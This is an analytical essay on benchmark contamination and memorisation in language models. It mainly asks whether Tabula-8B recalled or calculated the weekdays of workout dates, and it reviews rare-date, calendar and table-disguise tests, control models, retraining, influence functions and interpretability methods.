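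The evaluator should also check that the rare dates are in fact rare. They can count the dates in an open web corpus instead of the closed training data, because a date that is a thousand times rarer than another in one large collection of web text is probably much rarer in others too.

### The Temporal Reasoning Dataset

In *Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs*, Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues (2026) similarly moved questions into the future, but did not match each date to a twin. Their Temporal Reasoning Dataset has question templates in ten languages that a program fills with dates and times. They put 104,000 questions to each of eight models: four versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, two models from Mistral and two from Cohere. All eight came out in 2024 or earlier, so the results do not describe current models. They told the models to give only the answer, which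 ruled out written reasoning.

| Task | Example | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Today is 2 August 2025. What is the date in 10 days? | Reasoning |
| Duration | How many days are there from 20 to 29 March 2025? | Reasoning |
| Recurrence | Something happens every 7 days from 23 February 2025. When is the second time? | Reasoning |
| Intervals | If today is 14 August 2025, when does next week begin and end? | Memorisation |
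| Day of the week | What day of the week is 22 September 2025? | Memorisation |

To test accuracy over time, Mazzia and colleagues asked 100 questions for each combination of four tasks, ten languages and eight years between 2025 and 2095. Accuracy on date arithmetic and the other reasoning tasks held steady throughout. On weekdays and intervals, most models' accuracy fell sharply after 2050, with a marked drop around 2055. The paper charts the fall, averaged over languages, but gives no figures for individual years. They conclude that the models relied on memorised pairs of dates and weekdays instead of a formula, and that web text contains few dates from the second half of the century.

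The result fits that explanation, but the labels in the table are not evidence for it, because Mazzia and colleagues assigned them when they designed the dataset. They assumed that weekdays and intervals depend on stored knowledge of the calendar. A question about next week also requires some addition once the model knows today's weekday. A model that gets the weekday wrong will usually get the interval wrong too, so the two falls may have a single cause.

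Date arithmetic is also a weak control. Most questions in the test over time involved adding or subtracting 4 to 8 days. To do this in 2095, a model changes the day, and sometimes the month, but nearly always copies the year. Finding the weekday requires calculating with the year. The steady date arithmetic scores therefore show that the models could read and write unusual years, but not that they could calculate with them. A better control would be a calculation that uses the year, such as counting the days from 1 January 2025 to the date in the question.

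Mazzia and colleagues see another sign of memorisation in the results across the five difficulty levels. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, while accuracy on weekdays and intervals hardly changed. But a weekday question contains only a date, so these questions differed between levels only in their range of dates, which ended in 2025 at the easiest level and in 2036 at the hardest. Zeller's formula is no harder to apply to a date in 2036, so a model that calculated weekdays would also have scored about the same at every level.

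Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, such as a remark about a brother's new motorcycle, lowered weekday accuracy by as much as 10 to 22 points. An evaluator who compares common and rare dates should therefore change only the date in the prompt.

### The same date in another language

Changing the language of the test also keeps the rule the same while varying how often the answers appear in training data, because a date may appear with its weekday far more often in English text than in Hindi. Claude 3 Haiku named the right weekday for all 100 dates in English but for only 33 each in Hindi and Japanese. It got at least 99 percent of date additions right in all three languages, so it had no general difficulty with dates in Hindi or Japanese.

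Part of such a gap may come from the marking, which required an exact match. In Arabic, all four Claude models scored 68 to 70 percent on weekdays, although three of them scored at least 94 percent in Hindi. A score of 70 percent is close to five sevenths, the score expected if the marking rejected the models' spelling of two of the seven weekdays. Evaluators who compare languages should read the answers marked wrong before counting them as errors.

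Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a gap in the opposite direction, scoring 0.980 on the memorisation tasks in Hindi but 0.380 in English. Mazzia and colleagues suggest that Hindi text might contain certain pairs of dates and weekdays unusually often, or that the model might split dates differently in the two scripts.

However, the English figure appears to be a mistake in the table. In the paper's results for individual tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 1.000 on English weekdays and 0.850 on English intervals, which average 0.925. The figure of 0.380 is the average for Cohere's Command R+, which scored 0.750 and 0.010 on the same tasks. The table's English column lists 0.925 next to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the column seems to be out of order. On weekdays alone, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.990 in Hindi and 1.000 in English, a difference too small to need explaining.

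### Other reasons why rare dates might be harder

A model might do worse on rare dates because they are harder for it to parse. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. Many tokenisers build their longer tokens from strings that are frequent in text, so they may split a common date between the month, day and year but split a rare one within those parts. For example, Llama 3's tokeniser splits 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, into 102, 716 and 06.

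Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measured how far a tokeniser departs from a clean split into year, month and day:

F = 0.10 s + 0.10 d + 0.05 (N − N₀) + 0.30 θ

Here s is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up a year, month or day, and d is 1 if it loses the separators between them. N − N₀ is the number of extra tokens compared with a clean split, and θ measures how much the two sets of tokens differ. A clean split gives F = 0. The researchers chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that they have not rigorously evaluated the measure.

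F had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy on questions about dates across six models and four periods, so accuracy tended to be lower where dates were more fragmented. GPT-4o-mini answered 70.5 percent of questions correctly for dates from 2010 to 2025 and 58.2 percent for later dates, while F for GPT-4o's tokeniser rose from 0.22 to 0.30.

Fragmentation can't explain the whole pattern. Bhatia and colleagues report that accuracy rose and fell over the four periods in the same way for Llama-3.1-8B, although F for Llama 3's tokeniser barely changed, from 0.27 for present dates to 0.30 for future ones. They also note that the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy is not very strong, partly because some tokenisers fragment dates equally in every period. Tokenisers tend to split dates oddly because those dates are rare, so we would expect a correlation even if only rarity affected accuracy.

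If the developer has published the tokeniser, an evaluator can remove most of this problem by running both dates in each pair through it and keeping only the pairs whose dates it splits in the same way. The tokenisers of Llama 2 and Phi, a family of small models from Microsoft, split every number into single digits, so they split 2021 and 2049 in the same way.

Calculations with larger numbers may also be harder. The date 30 November falls on a Tuesday in 2021, 2049 and 1993. In Zeller's formula, the sum to be divided by 7 is 52 for 2021, 87 for 2049 and 143 for 1993, because the formula uses the last two digits of the year. A model that instead counts from a recent date it remembers must count equally far to reach 1993 and 2049. Asking about all three years therefore helps to separate the explanations.

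| Cause of the errors | Where accuracy should be lowest |
|---|---|
| The pair is rare in text | 2049, if open corpora confirm that it is rarer than 1993 |
| The formula involves large numbers | 1993 |
| The date is far from one that the model remembers | 1993 and 2049 about equally |
| The tokeniser splits the date oddly | Whichever year it splits differently from 2021 |

The Temporal Reasoning Dataset covered only 2025 and later, so its rarest dates were also the furthest from the present and had the largest numbers in the formula. A lack of text still explains the sharp drop around 2055 more easily than larger numbers do, because larger numbers would more likely cause a gradual decline.

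### Other calendars

A calendar that people write about less is another source of rare associations. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) used the Japanese calendar, which counts years from the start of each emperor's era. The year 2015 is Heisei 27, and 2025 is Reiwa 7 because the Reiwa era began in 2019. Eleven models had to give the date ten years after a given date, always with a change of era in between. The rule is the same for every change of era, but text about recent eras is much more common.

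The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b was right 99 percent of the time when the answer fell in Reiwa, the current era, and 82 percent when it fell in Heisei, the one before. All the Japanese and English models had low accuracy on the two earliest era changes, in 1912 and 1926. Even DeepSeek V3, one of the two most advanced models tested, did poorly on these. Yet the Japanese models converted single years between the Japanese and Gregorian calendars almost perfectly in every era tested, so they had learned when the eras began.

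The developers of llm-jp-3-13b have published its training data, so Sasaki and colleagues could count how often each era's years appear in it. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.996 with the average count for the answer's era, and 0.51 with the average count for the question's era. These counts are better evidence than an assumption about what web text contains, but the correlation rests on only four changes of era. Anything else that increases from older to newer eras would correlate with accuracy too. In another task, recalling people's birth years in the Japanese calendar, accuracy did not rise with how often the years appeared.

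*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2026) tested conversions between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Indian Shaka calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date some days or weeks later in another. The paper set "today" to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, which produced 37,380 questions. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 got 34.5 percent right on average. Accuracy tended to improve as past dates approached the present, then fell sharply for future dates.

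Even this average overstates the models' ability. Half the questions were yes-or-no, and the right answer was always yes, so a model could score well on them by agreeing. On the questions that required a date, GPT-4o scored highest of the six models, with 41.4 percent.

Four of the six models scored 3 to 13 points higher on questions about festivals than on those about ordinary dates. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the many festival dates in training data, but they did not count those dates. Unlike the models in the Temporal Reasoning Dataset, these six wrote out some reasoning, typically 150 to 300 tokens. They still did worse on future dates, so a little written reasoning does not guarantee that a model can manage without memorised dates.

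### Changing the rule

An evaluator can also keep the common date and change the calendar rule. Suppose every month had 30 days and 1 January 2021 was still a Friday. Then 30 November would come 329 days later, which is exactly 47 weeks, so it would also be a Friday. The calculation is simpler than the real one, but the answer in the training data, "Tuesday", would be wrong.

Wrong answers on this test are informative. A model that miscounts could give any of the six wrong weekdays, so if its wrong answers match the real calendar much more often than one time in six, it is ignoring the new rule. It might be recalling the real weekday or calculating it with the usual formula, so the test works best alongside rare dates.

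A model can also fail because it has not understood the instructions. To check for this, the evaluator can ask how many days February has under the new rule. If the model answers 28, its weekday mistakes show only that it did not understand the rule. A milder change, such as moving every weekday forward by three, is less useful because a model could still answer correctly by recalling the real weekday, such as "Tuesday", and counting three days forward.

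### Hiding names and changing values

With tables, researchers more often leave the task alone and disguise the data. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, took eight well-known public tables, including a list of passengers on the Titanic, and made three altered versions of each:

- In the resampled version, a program drew each column's values separately, so the values were realistic but the rows were not.
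- In the obfuscated version, codes replaced the column names and the categories.
- In the swapped version, the names stayed the same, but every value in a column became a different one, always in the same way.

Silvestri and colleagues hid a fifth of the values in a row and had seven models choose the right ones from five options. In a second task, the models had to pick the real row from a set that included four fakes. Both tasks mainly used rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess. They counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing on the original table.

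On the Titanic table, every model filled in the hidden values more accurately than random guessing. Accuracy stayed fairly high on the resampled version, so part of the advantage came from knowing which values are common in each column. It fell substantially on the obfuscated and swapped versions, which suggests that the models also used knowledge tied to the original names and values. The researchers found contamination in four of the eight tables (Titanic, a census table, a table of credit card defaults and the Iris flower measurements), though not in every model.

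Older tests, which require a model to reproduce rows, had missed some of this. None of the six models given this kind of test reproduced a row of the census table in 250 attempts. A model can therefore contain useful information about a table without being able to reproduce its rows.

However, a model might beat random guessing with general knowledge alone. On the Titanic table, for example, it might use the fact that first-class passengers paid more. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how much contamination raised scores on ordinary prediction tasks, and they warn that a negative result does not show that a model has never seen a table.

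This method tests for knowledge of a particular table, so it can miss task leakage. If an evaluator renamed the columns of the workout log, the input would still contain a date and a list of weekdays, and the model could still recall the answer. A steady score after renaming is therefore no evidence against task leakage. Replacing the dates with codes would prevent both recall and calculation, so the score would fall whichever the model had been using.

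### Values that no rule can supply

Weekdays are awkward to test because a model can either recall or calculate them. *NumLeak* instead asks for economic and climate figures given only a date. No formula gives the stock market's return in a particular month, so a model that gets it right must have some memory of it.

The researchers tested nine leading language models on figures including the market excess return, which is how much more the US stock market earned in a month than a safe investment. The strongest models' answers had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect. These models did better on this figure than on five others from the same data library. Smaller models recalled less. The method also worked for US unemployment, inflation and temperature records.

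For months after 2025, the models gave a usable number only 21 to 57 percent of the time, but the correlation for those numbers was still about 0.99. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation would have missed that the models had stopped answering about half the questions or more. Evaluators who use rare keys need to count missing answers separately.

A model's failure to answer also doesn't prove that it lacks the information. In *NumLeak*, adding one line before the prompt stopped 99.8 percent of attempts to extract the values. Commercial providers often add their own instructions, which outside evaluators cannot see, and these could hide memorised facts in the same way.

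If someone tests a model's forecasting by giving it data up to 2019 and asking it to predict 2020, the model may remember what happened. Leaving the 2020 figures out of the prompt is not enough to make this a test of prediction.

### Data newer than the model

The obvious remedy is to test the model on data from after its training. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026) compared a system of several language model agents with AutoML, software that automatically chooses and tunes conventional prediction methods. The agents matched or beat AutoML on five older public tables, which the language models had probably seen, but did substantially worse on six tables released after the models' training data ended.

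AutoML, which learns each table from scratch, did consistently well on both the old and the new tables, which suggests that the new ones are not simply harder. However, the comparison covers only eleven tables, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect language models more than AutoML, such as how much general knowledge helps.

A test built from new data cannot have been copied into the training data, but task leakage is still possible unless the answers are also new. For example, a workout log from next month cannot be in any model's training data. But its dates have appeared alongside their weekdays in calendars, timetables and announcements for years, so a model may have memorised the pairs. A new test about the types of old Pokémon would have the same weakness. A test on next month's Bitcoin prices would not, because those prices cannot be in any training data.

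Testing a model on values from after its training data excludes memorised test values but not familiarity with the earlier part of each series, as *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) notes. The paper compares conventional forecasting methods with models already trained on large collections of time series. Each method had to predict January 2025 to June 2026 for 101 monthly series of US economic data, and most of that period came after the training data of the models under test. AutoARIMA, a conventional statistical method, came first. From November 2025 onwards, TimesFM-3, Google's forecasting model, did worse than every method except the simplest baselines.

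### Models that reason in writing or use tools

All these tests are harder to interpret when a model can write out its reasoning, because it can then calculate answers it does not remember. The results for current models come mainly from Han and Liu. Without written reasoning, the open models from 2025 and 2026 in their study often named the right weekday, but almost never the right day in the rarer Chinese 60-day cycle. The table shows the percentage of these Chinese day names that each model got right.

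| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 4 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not tested | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 98 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 5 percent. The two Qwen3.8 models succeeded because they had memorised at least one date with its Chinese day name and could count from there. Nearly all their written attempts contained a correct date and day name, and 94 to 97 percent contained the correct count. Raising the limit on reasoning length increased their scores to 92 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and 87 percent for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

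The comparison between weekdays and day names is limited because a cycle of 60 is harder to work with than a cycle of 7, and because Han and Liu added the weekday questions only after a first look at their results. But the gap between the two columns does not depend on the weekdays, and it shows that a current model can fail almost completely on rare associations when it has to answer immediately, yet get nearly all of them right when it can reason first.

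A current model that writes out its reasoning would therefore probably name the weekday of 30 November 2049 as reliably as that of 30 November 2021. That would not show how the same model reaches its answer when it has to reply immediately. The evaluator should run the test in the same format as the evaluation whose score is in doubt, which for Tabula-8B means an immediate answer.

Asking a model not to explain its answer may not stop it from reasoning. Han and Liu told all their models to give only the facts, and set the Claude models to low effort. The Claude models still produced a median of 308 to 1,010 tokens per question about a day name, far more than a bare answer needs. Evaluators should check the token count, which they can often see even when the provider hides the reasoning.

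Tools can hide a lack of memorised facts even more thoroughly. Miao and colleagues also let GPT-4o write and run code that could call a function to convert dates between calendars. Its accuracy rose from 43 to 95 percent and stayed high for future dates. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 59 percent without such a tool.

Models also use tools when they don't need them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, including arithmetic such as 20 + 20. Telling a model not to use tools does not reliably stop it. Under that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B still made 639 calls on 450 multi-step tasks. To measure recall, an evaluator should disconnect the tools, including web search, instead of relying on the prompt.

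## Finding out whether the leak produced the score

The most direct way to check whether leaked data produced a score is to test a control model, which resembles the tested model but never trained on the suspect data. Searching the training data can establish that it contained the answers, and tests with rare dates can suggest that the model recalls them, but neither shows that the leak produced the score, because the model might have done as well without it. Gorla and Puduppully ran three control models on the workout questions. One got 94.2 percent right without any training on T4, only 5.2 points below Tabula-8B.

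### The control models

All three controls come from Llama 3-8B, as Tabula-8B does:

- Base Llama is Llama 3-8B with no further training.
- Alpaca is Llama 3-8B after one pass through 50,000 general instructions with good replies, such as a request for three tips on staying healthy. The instructions contained no tables.
- Alpaca+Q had the same instructions plus 10,000 rows from 20 other tables, written out in Tabula-8B's question format. The answer was always one of four numeric ranges, such as "less than 25.3", and never a weekday.

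Gorla and Puduppully trained Alpaca with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. Training on the 50,000 instructions took about 390 steps of 128 examples each. Tabula-8B's training took 40,000 steps and adjusted every weight, so Alpaca probably stayed much closer to Llama 3-8B than Tabula-8B did.

In the test, every model received the same four solved rows before each question and gave its most probable answer. Only the wording around the rows differed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the workouts and on three other datasets from Tabula-8B's top ten.

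| Dataset | Majority baseline | Base Llama | Alpaca | Alpaca+Q | Tabula-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton workouts | 21.2 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 94.2 | 99.4 |
| Pokémon | 14.0 | 67.7 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| Udemy courses | 31.6 | 70.6 | 94.2 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Bitcoin price | 26.3 | 17.5 | 32.6 | 82.9 | 99.1 |

Gorla and Puduppully made Alpaca+Q to find out how much a model gains from familiarity with numeric ranges, so they compare it with Tabula-8B only on the quartile tasks. Alpaca+Q's score on the workouts appears in an appendix table. For tasks like the weekday question, their main comparison uses Alpaca, which scores 78.2 points lower than Tabula-8B on the workouts. A reader who saw only that gap could easily credit T4 with nearly all of Tabula-8B's score.

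Base Llama scored 0.6 percent on the weekday questions, but random guessing among seven days would give about 14 percent. The model must have failed to give an acceptable answer to most of the questions, so its score does not measure how many weekdays it had memorised. It had the same problem with one set of Netflix share prices, scoring zero when guessing among four ranges would give 25 percent. Gardner and colleagues also found that Llama 3-8B did worse than guessing when it had no solved rows, and much better with one. They suggested that it needed an example to interpret the format.

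Base Llama named two thirds of the Pokémon types when given four examples, so something specific to the weekday prompts must have misled it. Reading its answers would probably show what that was. Gorla and Puduppully recommend that developers publish the raw predictions behind their scores, and in this case the predictions would be more informative than the scores.

Alpaca's 21.2 percent matches the majority baseline to one decimal place. Alpaca may have named the most frequent weekday every time, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, a low score from a model that handles the format badly is weak evidence about what it has memorised.

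An evaluator can avoid the format problem by taking the model's answer to be the weekday it gives the highest probability. If base Llama scored well this way, the ability must predate both Alpaca+Q and Tabula-8B, and fine-tuning only made it visible. The test takes one run of an open model over the workouts, which is probably less work than any other way to make progress on the question.

### Explanations for the 94.2 percent

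Ten thousand questions about numeric ranges are very unlikely to have taught Alpaca+Q which weekday each workout fell on. Some of the 20 tables probably contain dates, since they include gold prices and Roblox share prices, so an evaluator should check whether any also has a weekday column. If none does, the ability must come from Llama 3-8B, and practice with the format let the model use it. The same practice raised the score on a table of company employees from 10.1 to 50.8 percent, but on a dataset called Pakistan Intellectual Capital, accuracy fell from 28.1 to 2.4 percent.

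Practice with the format explains why the score rose, but not how the model found the weekdays. It may have recalled pairs of dates and weekdays from Llama's pretraining, calculated each weekday from the date, or counted from the solved rows in the prompt. The table shows what results to expect from each method if the evaluator changes the test.

| Change to the test | Recall | Calculation from the date | Counting from the solved rows |
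|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the solved rows | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| Move every weekday in the solved rows one day forward | True weekday | True weekday | Answers one day late |
| Move all dates, including those in the solved rows, 28 years ahead | Fall | Little change | Little change |

These predictions could be wrong. A model that recalls the true weekdays might shift its answer by a day to match the solved rows, which are all a day late. Removing the solved rows could also bring back the format problem. Gorla and Puduppully report none of these runs for Alpaca+Q. Tabula-8B kept its high score without solved rows in the 2024 evaluation, which counts against the third route for that model.

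Results on simpler weekday questions also make counting look unlikely. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3-8B 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every weekday and every distance from one to seven days. It got 29 right, or 59 percent, even though they took its answer to be whichever weekday it rated most likely. To count from a solved row, a model must also work out how many days separate two dates and discard the whole weeks, so it has more chances to go wrong.

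The 59 percent score is not a firm limit on the model's ability. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B scored 92 percent on similar questions with distances of up to a week. On months, the older model did better, with 143 out of 144 correct compared with 82 percent for the newer one. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring, and such differences can evidently change a score by tens of points.

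Calculating with a formula also looks difficult for these models, because Zeller's formula ends with a remainder after division by 7, and both papers report that the models fail at explicit questions about remainders, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. A model could still have some other internal method. On this evidence, recall from Llama's pretraining is the most likely explanation for Alpaca+Q's score, but nobody has run the tests that would settle it.

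If that explanation is right, the weekday test does have task leakage, but mainly from text that Meta has not published. The copy of the answers found in T4 would then have made little difference to the score.

### How much T4 could have added

If Alpaca+Q fairly represents Tabula-8B without T4, then T4 as a whole added 5.2 points. The weekday pairs can account for only part of that gain. Tabula-8B was also trained on about 24 million table rows in the exact format of the test, compared with 10,000 for Alpaca+Q, and greater familiarity with the format might explain the rest. The controls also used a different prompt template and fine-tuning method.

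Gorla and Puduppully do not say how many workouts were in the test, but the smallest number that fits all four rounded scores is 156, of which Tabula-8B got 155 right, Alpaca+Q 147, Alpaca 33 and base Llama 1. In a test of that size, the 5.2-point gap between Tabula-8B and Alpaca+Q is only eight workouts. The gap is probably not due to chance, because McNemar's statistic would be at least 6.4, above the usual threshold of 3.84, and it would be higher in a larger test.

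An evaluator could examine the workouts that only Tabula-8B got right by looking up their dates in T4 and comparing the counts with those for the other workouts. If these dates appear with their weekdays unusually often in T4 but not in ordinary web text, Tabula-8B probably learned the answers from T4. If the dates don't appear in T4, the extra points came from something else.

The comparison with Alpaca+Q is about what would have happened without T4, not how Tabula-8B found its answers. If the model had learned from both Llama's pretraining data and T4 that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday, removing either source would leave the answer intact. Each source would then seem to have no effect, even though the model was recalling the answer. The small gap therefore weakens the claim that T4 produced the score, but not the claim that the score reflects memory.

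T4 contained both Pokémon types and Bitcoin prices. Alpaca+Q came within 2.2 points of Tabula-8B on Pokémon but trailed it by 16.2 points on Bitcoin. The evidence that T4 affected the score is therefore much stronger for the prices than for the weekdays.

### What Tabula-8B's training rewarded

Only T4 rows with the weekday as their target gave Tabula-8B direct practice at the task, because Gardner and colleagues scored the model on nothing but its answer. For each row, the quantity that training reduced was:

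loss = − Σ log p(answer token | all tokens before it)

The sum covers only the answer tokens, but in ordinary pretraining a model has to predict every token, so any text with a date followed by its weekday gives it practice at predicting the weekday from the date.

Because each table had a single target, either all of its rows gave direct practice with weekdays or none did. The program's nine-to-one preference for text columns over numeric ones makes it possible to estimate which. If a table has both kinds, and c is the number of text columns that qualify, including the weekday, the chance that the weekday became the target is:

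0.9 / c

For a table of transit delays in which the weekday, the location and the type of incident all qualify as targets, the chance that the weekday was the target is 30 percent. Power grid tables consist mostly of numbers. If the weekday was the only text column in such a table, the chance was 90 percent. Power grid tables are the largest group of matches, and they may also be the most likely to have had weekdays as the target.

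Even then, most of those rows may have taught the model little. Gardner and colleagues let the model see earlier rows of the same table, with their answers, so that it would learn from solved examples. A training step covered about 600 rows in 24 sequences, or about 25 rows per sequence. If a power grid table has a row for each block of time, 25 neighbouring rows could easily fall on the same day. The model would have to recall the weekday only for the first of them and could copy it for the rest. Hundreds of rows might then give the model only a few chances to memorise the pair.

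If a table had one row per day and its rows stayed in order, the row above would always show the previous day's weekday, and the model could learn to count forward by one. T4 may therefore have taught Tabula-8B to use solved rows as well as to remember dates. Shuffling the rows would make copying and counting harder, so the model would have to rely more on memory.

Llama's pretraining had none of these restrictions and used nearly 1,900 times as many tokens as Tabula-8B's training on T4, so it is a more plausible main source for what the model learned about the weekdays of common dates. Anyone with both T4 and the training code, which Gardner and colleagues released, could replace these estimates with an exact count by selecting the targets again in the same way and listing the rows in which the model had to predict a weekday from a date.

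### Retraining with pairs removed or planted

The strongest test of a suspected leak is to retrain the model without the leaked data. For the weekday task, an evaluator would delete the weekday column from every T4 table that also has dates, retrain, and compare the scores. Deleting whole tables would be a worse test, because the model would also get less practice with table questions. The evaluator should also train a control model with a random text column deleted from the same tables instead, since any deletion shortens the rows and changes which column becomes the target.

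This test would take a moderate amount of compute for Tabula-8B. The final training run took about six days on eight A100 graphics processors, or roughly 1,150 processor-hours. Gardner and colleagues compared training methods using runs a tenth as long. Two runs of that length, one without weekdays and one without random columns, would take about 230 processor-hours, plus roughly 4 for each dataset tested. But short runs use fewer records, so they might not reveal an effect that appears only after full training.

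The main weakness of this experiment is that both versions would still start from Llama 3-8B. If the model trained without weekday columns still reached 99 percent, the pairs in T4 were unnecessary, but the model could be recalling pairs from Llama's pretraining data. To rule that out, somebody would have to pretrain a base model without dates and weekdays, which is far too expensive at Llama's scale but possible with smaller models, as Kandpal and colleagues showed for trivia. The deletion would also have to cover weekdays stored as numbers or written in other languages, or the training data would still contain the answers.

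An evaluator can rule out earlier knowledge by planting invented facts in the training data, as Chang and colleagues did with descriptions of imaginary subjects. To test for task leakage, an evaluator could assign one of seven colours at random to each of 2,000 dates, then add the colours of 1,000 dates to unrelated tables about buses, power grids and meal deliveries. The colours can't be calculated from the dates, and Llama's earlier training data can't contain them. After fine-tuning, the model should get about 14 percent right on the 1,000 dates left out of the tables. Any higher score on the planted dates must come from the planted records.

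The evaluator could then vary the number of records per date (10 or 800), the number of tables (one or many) and the role of the colour (target or part of the input), changing one condition at a time. The results would show how much each kind of record contributes to memory, which the count of 844 does not show. They would not show how Tabula-8B answered the workout questions, because weekdays repeat every seven days and may be easier to learn than random colours, which have no pattern.

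### Tracing influential documents

Retraining for every document is impossible, but influence functions estimate what would happen to an answer if one document had counted slightly more in training. In simplified form:

influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g lists how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the answer or the document. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights, and dividing by it accounts for some weights being easier to move than others. The influence is large when the change in weights that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable.

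*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks 5 million pretraining documents in this way for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, using two of Cohere's models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the top 500 documents (0.01 percent), but the answers to the reasoning questions did not. Individual documents also had much less influence on the reasoning questions. In three of the four cases, a document's influence on one mathematical question strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type, which suggests that the models had learned a method from such documents.

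The same comparison would suit the weekday task. If a model recalls weekdays, the most influential documents for 30 November 2021 should contain that date with "Tuesday", and those for another date should be different. If the model calculates weekdays, many of the same documents, such as pages that explain a weekday formula, should rank high for every date.

For Tabula-8B, an evaluator could rank the rows of T4 but not Llama's unpublished pretraining data, so the ranking could not show which of the two mattered more. Unlike a text search, it would still give almost no weight to rows in which the weekday was not the target. A list of the top documents could also miss a source that matters as a whole. If a model can learn the same pair from 844 records, each may have a tiny influence because the other 843 would make up for its loss. The method also relies on approximations, so an evaluator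 should confirm an important finding by retraining a small model without the documents in question.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data, usually through a short round of further training. Gorla and Puduppully mention it as a possible causal test of contamination, but they did not attempt it because they consider current methods unreliable for a corpus of T4's size.

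In a smaller version, an evaluator could make the model unlearn only the weekdays of half the test dates, then test it on all of them. If accuracy collapsed on the unlearned half and stayed high on the other, the model probably stored each date's weekday separately. If accuracy fell equally on both halves, the unlearning might have damaged a shared method of calculation, or the model's use of weekday names in general.

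It would be hard to confirm that unlearning had worked. The model might keep the pair but stop giving it as an answer, and a reworded question or a few new training examples could then bring it back. Unlearning also could not establish that T4 was the source, because it acts on the model rather than the corpus and would remove the memory of a Tuesday whether it came from a bus table or a news page.

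### Looking for weekday arithmetic inside models

When a model's weights are open, researchers can examine its internal state while it answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information in some of these activations by changing them and checking whether the answer changes.

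Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3-8B arrange the seven weekdays in a circle in calendar order. They located the circle by fitting each day's activations to one of seven evenly spaced points. Then they ran a question about one weekday, moved its point to the position of another, and replaced the rest of the weekday token's activations with averages. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in all of that layer's activations from a question about the other day. They concluded that the models use the circle to do weekday arithmetic.

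Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B does the arithmetic differently. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens around layer 18 and relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's MLP neurons. The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, months, hours and plain sums.

The best evidence for this comes from moving activations between questions. Copying the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Activations from the month question, copied into a plain sum, made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers like 114, the expected sum appeared in more than 60 percent of cases. Even when the model gave the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum and then failed to convert it, so a wrong answer doesn't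 prove that a model did no arithmetic.

The two findings are compatible. The model may use the circle to identify the weekday in the question, then reach the answer by ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the weekday's token throughout the model, but at the final token, where the answer forms, it appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Finding a circle of weekdays inside Tabula-8B would therefore be poor evidence that the model calculates its answers.

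Researchers can also read too much into the space between the points. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activations towards the next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations along the circle also barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the circle behaves like seven separate states.

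All this work starts from a weekday supplied by the question, whereas the workout task starts from a date. Bhatia and colleagues came closer to that task by tracing how models decide whether a string such as 03122025 is a valid date. In 100 strings across six formats, they found no separate mechanism for the calendar. The models mostly combined fragments of the date through learned associations, in an order that depended on the format. This fits recall better than calculation. However, checking whether a date is valid doesn't require knowing its weekday, and a tracing method can miss a mechanism it wasn't designed to find.

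The experiment with sums suggests a test for Tabula-8B. An evaluator would look for an internal number that depends on the year, month and day and determines the weekday, then copy it from one date's question into another's. If the answer changed to match the copied number, including for dates that are rare in text, the model must calculate at least part of the answer. The test would need little computing because it involves no retraining, but the search could take a specialist weeks. If the evaluator found no such number, the model might be recalling its answers or calculating them in a form the evaluator had not thought to look for.

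## Correcting the score and rebuilding the test

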